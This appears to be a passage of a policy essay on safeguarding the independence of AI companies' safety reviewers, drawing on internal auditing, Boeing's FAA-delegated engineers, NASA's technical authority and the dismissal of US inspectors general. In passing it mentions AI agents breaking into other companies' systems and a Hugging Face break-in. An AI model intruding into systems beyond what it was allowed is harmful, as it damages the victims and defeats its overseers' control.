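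Rewarding bad news would also be risky at an AI company. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't invent evidence, but an auditor who earned a bonus for every danger reported could exaggerate an uncertain one. Removing managers' influence over the auditor's career avoids creating that incentive.

### When the owner wants the finding buried

The owner in Tirole's model pays for truthful reports because they save money. An AI developer's owner may be in a different position. Suppose an internal auditor proves that a model has a dangerous fault. Delaying the release to fix it would cost the company 40. Releasing the model anyway would cause expected harm to outsiders of 200, of which the company expects to bear only 10 in lawsuits and lost customers. The owner is 30 better off if the release goes ahead, although society as a whole is much worse off.

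The auditor in this example can be completely independent of management and still make no difference, because the board receives the finding intact and decides to do nothing. The owner may wish that the auditor had found nothing, because a written warning could help the victims prove in court that the company knew. The Journal of Accountancy reported that some auditors in Rittenberg and Miller's study had felt pressure to keep findings from certain people, so that those people could plausibly deny knowing about them.

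The IIA tells auditors to consider the public interest in their work, but this affects what they examine more than whom they may tell. They must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. Where the company requires it, they must also consult lawyers or senior management before releasing a final report outside the company. If the board rejects a warning, the standards give the auditor nobody else to tell. An auditor who went to the press would probably break the profession's rules as well as an employment contract.

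These rules are useful because staff would tell auditors much less if they expected to read what they said in a newspaper, and publishing some findings about AI models would help attackers. But under these rules, the auditor can do very little for the public when the board and the public want different things.

The person the auditor is supposed to bypass may also control the board. Elon Musk chairs and controls SpaceX's board, so an auditor there who reported past him to the board would still be reporting to him. The standards even allow "board" to mean the head of the organisation when there is no separate governing body.

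Anthropic and OpenAI could do better, because the standards also allow for more than one governing body. Anthropic's chief auditor could report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as to the directors, and OpenAI's could report to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The findings would then reach people whose duty is not mainly to investors, though neither arrangement would give the auditor a right to publish them.

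Banks have a further safeguard, because their regulators can read internal auditors' reports and question the people who wrote them. A bank's board can ignore a warning but can't count on hiding it from the regulator. No American regulator has routine access of this kind to a frontier developer's safety reports, so a board that suppresses a finding can expect it to stay secret unless an employee speaks up or a court orders the company to release it.

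## Boeing: company engineers acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees make regulatory decisions on its behalf. The FAA must approve the design of a new model before airlines can carry passengers on it, and Boeing engineers do most of the checking that leads to the approval. Boeing pays these engineers, although they represent the government while they do this work.

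The FAA delegates this work because it has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* reports roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing.

### Who chooses, pays and hears the engineers

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to act for it for more than 50 years. Until 2005, it appointed each engineer itself, and a contact at the FAA oversaw each engineer's work. Under the programme that replaced this arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who act for the FAA. Boeing chose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. The unit had about 1,500 members when the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24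 engineers, about one for every 60 members.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, describes how this change put Boeing managers and advisers between the unit's members and the FAA's specialists. This spared the FAA many routine questions, but engineers with concerns usually raised them with Boeing first, and colleagues could explain them away. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would.

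Boeing needed unit members to find that its designs met the rules before its aircraft could be certified, and the members had the formal power to refuse. Few safety staff at AI companies have such a power.

### What the FAA didn't hear about the 737 MAX

Two almost new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

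In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including the review of MCAS safety documents, which it had at first kept for itself. The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which members of Boeing's unit knew something important about MCAS but did not tell the FAA.

- In 2013 a member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Colleagues feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later stressed that its staff had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the same record limits that to internal use.
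- In 2016 a member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design violated no real requirement.
- Several members knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four.

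No rule required the members to pass any of this on. They were supposed to determine whether the design complied with the regulations, and they interpreted that job narrowly.

The FAA's managers were also at fault, because they sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. A direct reporting line to the FAA would therefore have helped only if its managers had been willing to act.

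#### Boeing's survey of its unit

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the unit about undue pressure. Just over 520 members took part, of whom 39% said they had perceived it and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. Four fifths of those who had perceived pressure had done so more than once. Members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. The committee got the results from a whistleblower.

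The survey doesn't show how many people gave in to pressure, and those who had felt it may have been more likely to answer. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to the committee that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing how doesn't help much if they are afraid to report it. The two executives who had run the MAX programme told investigators they knew of the survey and didn't consider undue pressure a significant issue.

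### What Congress changed

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's, normally within 30 days, and lets it withdraw approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. Boeing still selects the candidates. The change helps to keep out unqualified people, but it gives less protection to a qualified member who annoys the company, because the provision does not let the FAA stop Boeing from moving that person to other work.

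The law also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a member's work for the FAA, with civil fines for individuals. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, the law defines interference to include threats, harassment, and other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. The provision on conflicting duties is unusually broad and could cover the two roles that members complained about in 2016. Members must report interference to an office at Boeing, which investigates before it reports to the FAA.

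Other provisions address the MAX more directly. Boeing may not forbid the engineers who act for the FAA to talk to the agency, and the FAA must give them advisers from its own staff. The FAA also can't delegate its review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. That check would have covered the assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds.

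### The room left for retaliation

The same law created a panel of experts from government, industry and universities, which interviewed more than 250 people. Its report, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, came out in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the unit's management, which is now under the company's chief aerospace safety officer. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

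Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some members said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Managers could also end up investigating safety complaints from their own part of the company.

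The panel heard that FAA managers had sometimes overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either group. So even if a member resisted pressure from Boeing, FAA managers could still overrule them.

Boeing's executives also had much more to gain from meeting their other bonus targets than from product safety, which accounted for only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

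### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's authorisation. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell noted that the FAA had renewed the wider authorisation in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, to make Boeing improve. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA renewed it for another three years from June 2025, after seeing improvement in most of the areas it reviewed.

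FAA officials had tried to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the officials had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on three inspections for the 787. The plan stopped after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

In the next, more careful attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue all certificates for both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

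This was a sensible way to test whether Boeing could check its own factories, though Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for. The test provides little evidence about the failure behind the MAX crashes, because the two aircraft that crashed could have matched the approved design and still had the faulty software. Preventing that kind of failure depends on whether engineers will speak up about a bad design. The FAA has promised that its inspectors will also watch whether Boeing's employees can report safety issues without fear of retribution, but this is much harder to measure than production quality.

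### The directors' duty to oversee safety

Boeing's directors heard little about safety before the crashes. Edward Pierson, a former manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to them in February 2019 about exhausted workers and the risk of defects. None of them answered, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that they had failed to oversee safety at all.

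In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the case against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She applied a test that goes back to a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they do either of two things in bad faith:

1. They make no real effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to the board.
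2. They have such a system but consciously ignore what it shows, including clear warnings.

"Bad faith" means the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and shareholders rarely win these cases. But in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a similar claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The court held that a board must try in good faith to monitor a risk that is "mission critical", as food safety was for Blue Bell.

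Zurn found that aircraft safety was just as central to Boeing. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for it, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers raised it only when they chose to. Boeing's dealings with the FAA did not replace board oversight, because they did not inform the directors. Zurn also accepted that the shareholders had a case under the second part of the test, because the board had allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

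The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, not whether the directors were liable. The directors settled within months for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from the employees who act for the FAA.

#### What this means for an AI developer

The board of a Delaware AI company would be wise to have a regular way of hearing about dangerous models. If it set up a safety committee by the White House Accord's January deadline, and the committee received and discussed reports, the board would probably satisfy the first part of the test. The second part would matter if, for example, directors deliberately did nothing after learning that agents had broken into other companies' systems.

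The duty doesn't require a board to halt a model, appoint experts, admit outside evaluators or publish anything. If directors hear a serious warning, discuss it honestly and release the model anyway, a court will normally treat the release as a business decision, unless they knowingly broke the law. The reporting system also doesn't have to work well. If OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in never reached its board, that alone would not make the directors liable.

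It is also uncertain how far the duty covers dangers that no law regulates. Blue Bell and Boeing both had to follow detailed safety regulations, and Delaware's courts are much more reluctant to blame directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk. California's SB 53 gives shareholders of an AI company some law to cite, but it mostly requires the company to follow and disclose its own policies.

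Only shareholders can bring such a case, and they sue over harm to the company, so people injured by a model can't use this route. Shareholders also need evidence, and in 2025 Delaware limited the company records they can usually inspect mainly to formal documents such as board minutes. That limit may matter less where the complaint is that safety never appears in the minutes. Delaware's rulings also don't bind the Texas courts that would judge SpaceX's directors.

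### NASA's technical authority

NASA separated its safety decisions from its schedules after it lost the space shuttle Columbia and seven astronauts in February 2003. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The shuttle programme, which had to meet launch dates, could waive its own technical requirements and paid for much of the safety work meant to check it.

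The accident's investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and decide on all waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. They are funded separately from the programmes they check and have their own reporting line to NASA's administrator, the head of the agency. A programme manager who wants an exception to a requirement needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it. If they disagree, they can take the dispute up level by level to the administrator.

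In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off the tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would have left less time for later flights to the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin judged the risk correctly.

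The authority had still made an important difference. In 2003 the engineers' request had got no further than the programme's managers, whereas in 2006 the head of the agency, Griffin, had to overrule two named officials and explain his decision in public. But neither official was independent of Griffin, just as an internal auditor is not independent of the board.

NASA faced pressure from its contractor Boeing in 2024, after thrusters failed on the company's Starliner capsule on its way to the International Space Station. Boeing maintained that the capsule could safely bring its two astronauts home. NASA's reviewers, including the technical authorities, were not satisfied, and the agency brought the capsule back without them. NASA's leaders said the loss of two shuttles had influenced their decision.

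### What AI developers can borrow

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has called for AI companies to use methods from aviation and nuclear power, which have licensing regulators and agreed technical standards. A Boeing engineer who rejects a part can cite a rule that Boeing didn't write, and the aircraft can't enter service without a certificate. A reviewer at Google or OpenAI mostly applies a policy that the company wrote and can revise, and no American law requires a licence to release a model.

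Standards would not have been enough, though. The engineers who knew about MCAS kept quiet partly because it broke no specific requirement, and AI models have many more dangers that nobody has written a rule for. Reviewers therefore need a duty to report serious concerns as well as violations, and a way to do so without going through their managers. OpenAI instead limits whom Apollo Research's evaluators can talk to, which puts the company in much the same position as the Boeing managers who stood between the unit and the FAA.

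The FAA could take certification back from Boeing because it still had inspectors who could do the work. A new AI agency that let developers test and certify their own models from the start might never have that option, and it would find it hard to tell when a company's reviewers were wrong. Governments might still be tempted to delegate because, like the FAA, they have few experts.

Boeing's unit had legal duties to the FAA, but its members still had reason to fear the managers who set their salaries. This strengthens the case for letting a board committee control the pay and budget of the people who judge an AI company's models. A developer can make this change without waiting for a regulator.

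A company could also adopt NASA's rule on exceptions. Someone not responsible for meeting a release date would have to approve any departure from the company's safety policy in writing, and an executive who overruled that person would have to give the board written reasons. A controlling founder could still insist on the release, but the board's minutes would then contain a warning that shareholders could later find.

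## Inspectors general: officials whom the president can dismiss

NASA's technical authorities can take a dispute as far as the head of the agency. An inspector general, who audits and investigates a US federal agency from within, can go further, because the law requires inspectors general to report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. But the president can dismiss most of the important ones, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in one night.

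### What protects an inspector general

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. The Watergate scandal had led it to want independent auditors inside the departments, according to The Washington Times (2025). There are now more than 70 federal inspectors general. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent and must choose them "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability", according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

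Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't halt a programme or make an agency accept their advice. The law protects their work in several ways.

- **Investigations.** With narrow exceptions, agency officials can't stop an inspector from opening an investigation, completing it or issuing a subpoena.
- **Records.** Inspectors have a right to see the agency's records.
- **Publication.** They report to Congress every six months, and disclose any interference. For example, the inspector at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, stated in GAO Office of Inspector General's *Spring Semiannual Report* (2026) that there had been none.
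- **Budget.** Congress votes a separate sum for the inspector's office in each cabinet department, so the department's head can't quietly spend it on something else. Some other inspectors depend on money that their agency controls.
- **Removal.** The president must give Congress 30 days' notice, with "detailed and case-specific reasons".
- **Replacement.** When a post falls vacant, the inspector's first assistant takes over unless the president picks another experienced official from an inspector general's office.

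Congress added the replacement rule and the requirement to give detailed reasons in 2022. Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, citing only a loss of confidence, and had refused to elaborate when lawmakers asked. But Congress did not restrict which reasons a president could give.

### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the White House personnel office sent the inspectors two-sentence emails dismissing them because of "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had received no notice. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) counts 18 agencies that lost their inspectors, one more than most accounts. Of the cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept theirs.

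Eight of the inspectors sued. The government replied that the president could remove them without showing cause and did not have to wait 30 days. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the Act, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025).

1. A court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, which money can't put right later.
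2. The Act entitled the inspectors to 30 more days in office, not to keep their jobs. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), Reyes wrote that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".
3. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have notified Congress and removed them again a month later. She had observed at an earlier hearing that he could also put them on leave in the meantime.

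Reyes postponed two questions until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*: whether the Act's limits on the president were constitutional, and whether the inspectors could claim other remedies, such as back pay. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment. The Senate has meanwhile confirmed successors to six of the eight inspectors.

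### The offices in 2026

Some of the successors are close to the people they are supposed to check. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported in August that Cheryl Mason, the inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to its secretary. She ended the inspector general's public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they were distracting senior staff. Drafts of one report show that she cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors. Mason says her office is still independent and that she alone makes the final decisions.

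Inspectors general in the cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits on average in the first half of the fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Smaller staffs explain part of the drop. *Weakening the watchdogs*, by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, found that the average cabinet inspector general's office lost 10% of its staff in the administration's first year.

Other inspectors have been more aggressive than their critics expected. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* describes how Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at Homeland Security, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign run by the department's secretary, Kristi Noem. In March 2026 he told Congress that she and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. Members of both parties attacked her over it, and Trump dismissed her soon afterwards. Cuffari may have succeeded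 partly because the White House already wanted her gone.

#### Which protections held

The notice rule gave the inspectors very little protection in 2025, when the president ignored it and Congress let him. The rule delays a dismissal so that others can object, which helps only if the president obeys it and Congress is willing to penalize him for the dismissal.

The replacement rule has worked better, and Executive Functions argues that few people have noticed. When Trump has chosen an acting inspector himself, he has picked someone the 2022 law allows and written to Congress with reasons, while denying that Congress can limit his power to remove anyone. Most of the posts that need Senate confirmation are vacant, so career officials run those offices. The rule probably works because a president gains less from a dismissal if he can't immediately put an ally in the job. But it does not make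 the acting inspectors bold, and one senior official told NOTUS that they were "scared to death to do anything". The rule also stops helping once the Senate confirms an ally.

Inspectors general have a right to their agency's records, but they depend on the agency's cooperation to get them. Homeland Security denied its inspector general access to at least eight databases, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*, and the inspector general wrote that one refusal was impeding a criminal investigation.

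Budgets have held up better where Congress controls the money. Government Executive (2026) noted that Congress rejected many of the deep cuts to agencies that Trump requested for 2026, though he has asked for more cuts. The Federal Housing Finance Agency gets its money from the companies it regulates. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* reported in October that the agency's director, Bill Pulte, was moving to cut the inspector general's budget by more than 60%. The inspector general's office had earlier handled an inquiry into whether Pulte had improperly obtained political opponents' mortgage records. Its staff told Congress they would have to end essentially all criminal investigations. Whatever Pulte's motive, an AI company's safety budget is more like this office's budget than one set by Congress, because the executives whose decisions the safety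 team examines can usually cut it.

### Dismissal for cause and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress gave the heads of some agencies stronger protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Unlike a notice requirement, this standard, called dismissal for cause, gives commissioners a right to stay when the president merely disagrees with them. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress used similar terms for dozens of other bodies.

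In March 2025 Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the dissenters replied that the Constitution contains no general rule on removal and that early American views varied far more than the majority admitted.

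The Court made an exception the same day for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. One governor, Lisa Cook, keeps her job while her case continues.

The Court also left open whether Congress can still protect lower officials. In October a federal judge upheld such protection in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). The government could dismiss Maurene Comey, a prosecutor, only for a cause related to "the efficiency of the service", and it had given no such cause. The judge reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay up to the day she took another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. She got a remedy that the inspectors general could not, because the law entitled her to the job but entitled them only to a month's warning. But the ruling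 came 15 months after her dismissal, and she did no work for the government in that time.

*Slaughter* is about the president's powers, so it doesn't stop a private company from promising its safety staff that it will dismiss them only for cause. But the ruling does affect the companies indirectly, because the FTC is the agency most likely to enforce the White House Accord, and the president who signed the Accord can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

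### Independent agencies inside AI companies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), written before the Court took away the FTC's protections, Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed that AI labs borrow the protections of independent agencies. He argued that an independent board isn't enough if the chief executive controls the staff who inform it.

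His main example was OpenAI as it stood in October 2024. Its preparedness testers reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them or the testers from removal. If the testers found a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it when to overrule him.

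Caputo wanted the company to protect members of both groups from removal and to require the board to ratify appointments. The groups would report directly to the board and draw on a fund that did not depend on the company's growth, so that members wouldn't fear for their livelihoods if they opposed the chief executive. He didn't specify how long members should serve but pointed to the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which funds itself with interest on government securities.

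These protections would help against a hired chief executive. They are weaker against an owner who can replace the directors who granted them, like the founder with 64% of the votes in the earlier example.

| Protection | How a board could grant it | What a controlling owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Appoint the head of safety for, say, five years | Have a new board end the term early and pay compensation, or wait for it to expire |
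| Dismissal for cause | Write a narrow definition of cause into the contract | Have a new board break the contract and pay damages |
| Second audience | Let the head of safety report to a regulator or another outside body | Stop future reports, unless the outside body can enforce its right to them |
| Protected budget | Pay money into a trust that the company can't draw on | Stop adding to the trust, or withhold computing power and access to models |

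Suppose the head of safety earns $2 million a year and has four years left on a contract that allows dismissal only for cause. If the founder's new board dismisses them for blocking a release, the company may owe about $8 million. American courts rarely force a private employer to take back a senior employee under a contract, so the clause mainly makes the dismissal more expensive. If delaying the release by a month would cost the company $100 million, the founder will find $8 million cheap. A much larger payment would deter the founder, but it would also give the head of safety a reason to provoke a dismissal.

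The owner also doesn't need to dismiss anyone if someone else can take over the decision. A contract could treat a loss of authority as a dismissal, but the remedy would again be money, which doesn't make the model safer.

Putting money in a trust works better, as Meta's Oversight Board has found, but only for money already paid. Safety testers also need computing power and the models, which a trust can't set aside for them.

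A second audience is the hardest protection for an owner to revoke, because the owner can't recall a report that an outsider has already read. The inspectors' experience suggests that the audience must also be willing to act and beyond the owner's control. A board committee elected with the founder's votes would therefore be a poor choice, and a state attorney general would be a better one, particularly under an agreement that the company can't end without the state's consent, like OpenAI's with California.

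A protection will last only if the company promises it to an outsider who can enforce it, or if it rests on directors whom the owner can't remove, such as those Anthropic's trust elects. Caputo himself thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

### The case against officials nobody can dismiss

The majority in *Slaughter* also argued against this kind of independence in general. Officials answer to the president because he can dismiss them, and he answers to the voters. If he can't dismiss them, voters can't tell whom to blame for a bad decision. The Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It added that officials freed from the president often become more dependent on Congress.

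Similarly, a head of safety at an AI company with a guaranteed job might block a useful medical model out of excessive caution, and some of the harm would fall on patients. Without the chief executive's control, this person might also start to care too much about the approval of former colleagues or of officials who could offer the next job. Caputo concedes that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go towards the benefits of AI.

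He answers that a president is accountable to the public, including many of the people a bad decision would hurt, while a chief executive is accountable to shareholders, who may profit from a release that harms others. The argument for dismissal at will is therefore much weaker in a company, especially one whose chief executive also holds most of the shareholder votes. But a safety team wouldn't necessarily represent the public any better, since nobody elects its members either.

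Allowing dismissal only for cause is a reasonable compromise, because the company can then remove a head of safety for neglect or misconduct but not for an unwelcome judgement. The company could also limit the damage from a mistaken judgement by letting the head of safety delay a release only until the full board votes on it and records its reasons. The executive under examination shouldn't decide what counts as misconduct.

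The government has also had trouble overseeing its inspectors general. Their council examines complaints against its own members, but a lawyer who challenged it objected that it has no chain of command to the president, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that the GAO has found flaws in how inspectors are overseen.

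The lawyer represented Cuffari, whose fellow inspectors general recommended in 2024 that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct. Biden left him in place. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would have let Biden remove Cuffari for proven misconduct and barred Trump from dismissing him in 2026 merely for investigating Noem.
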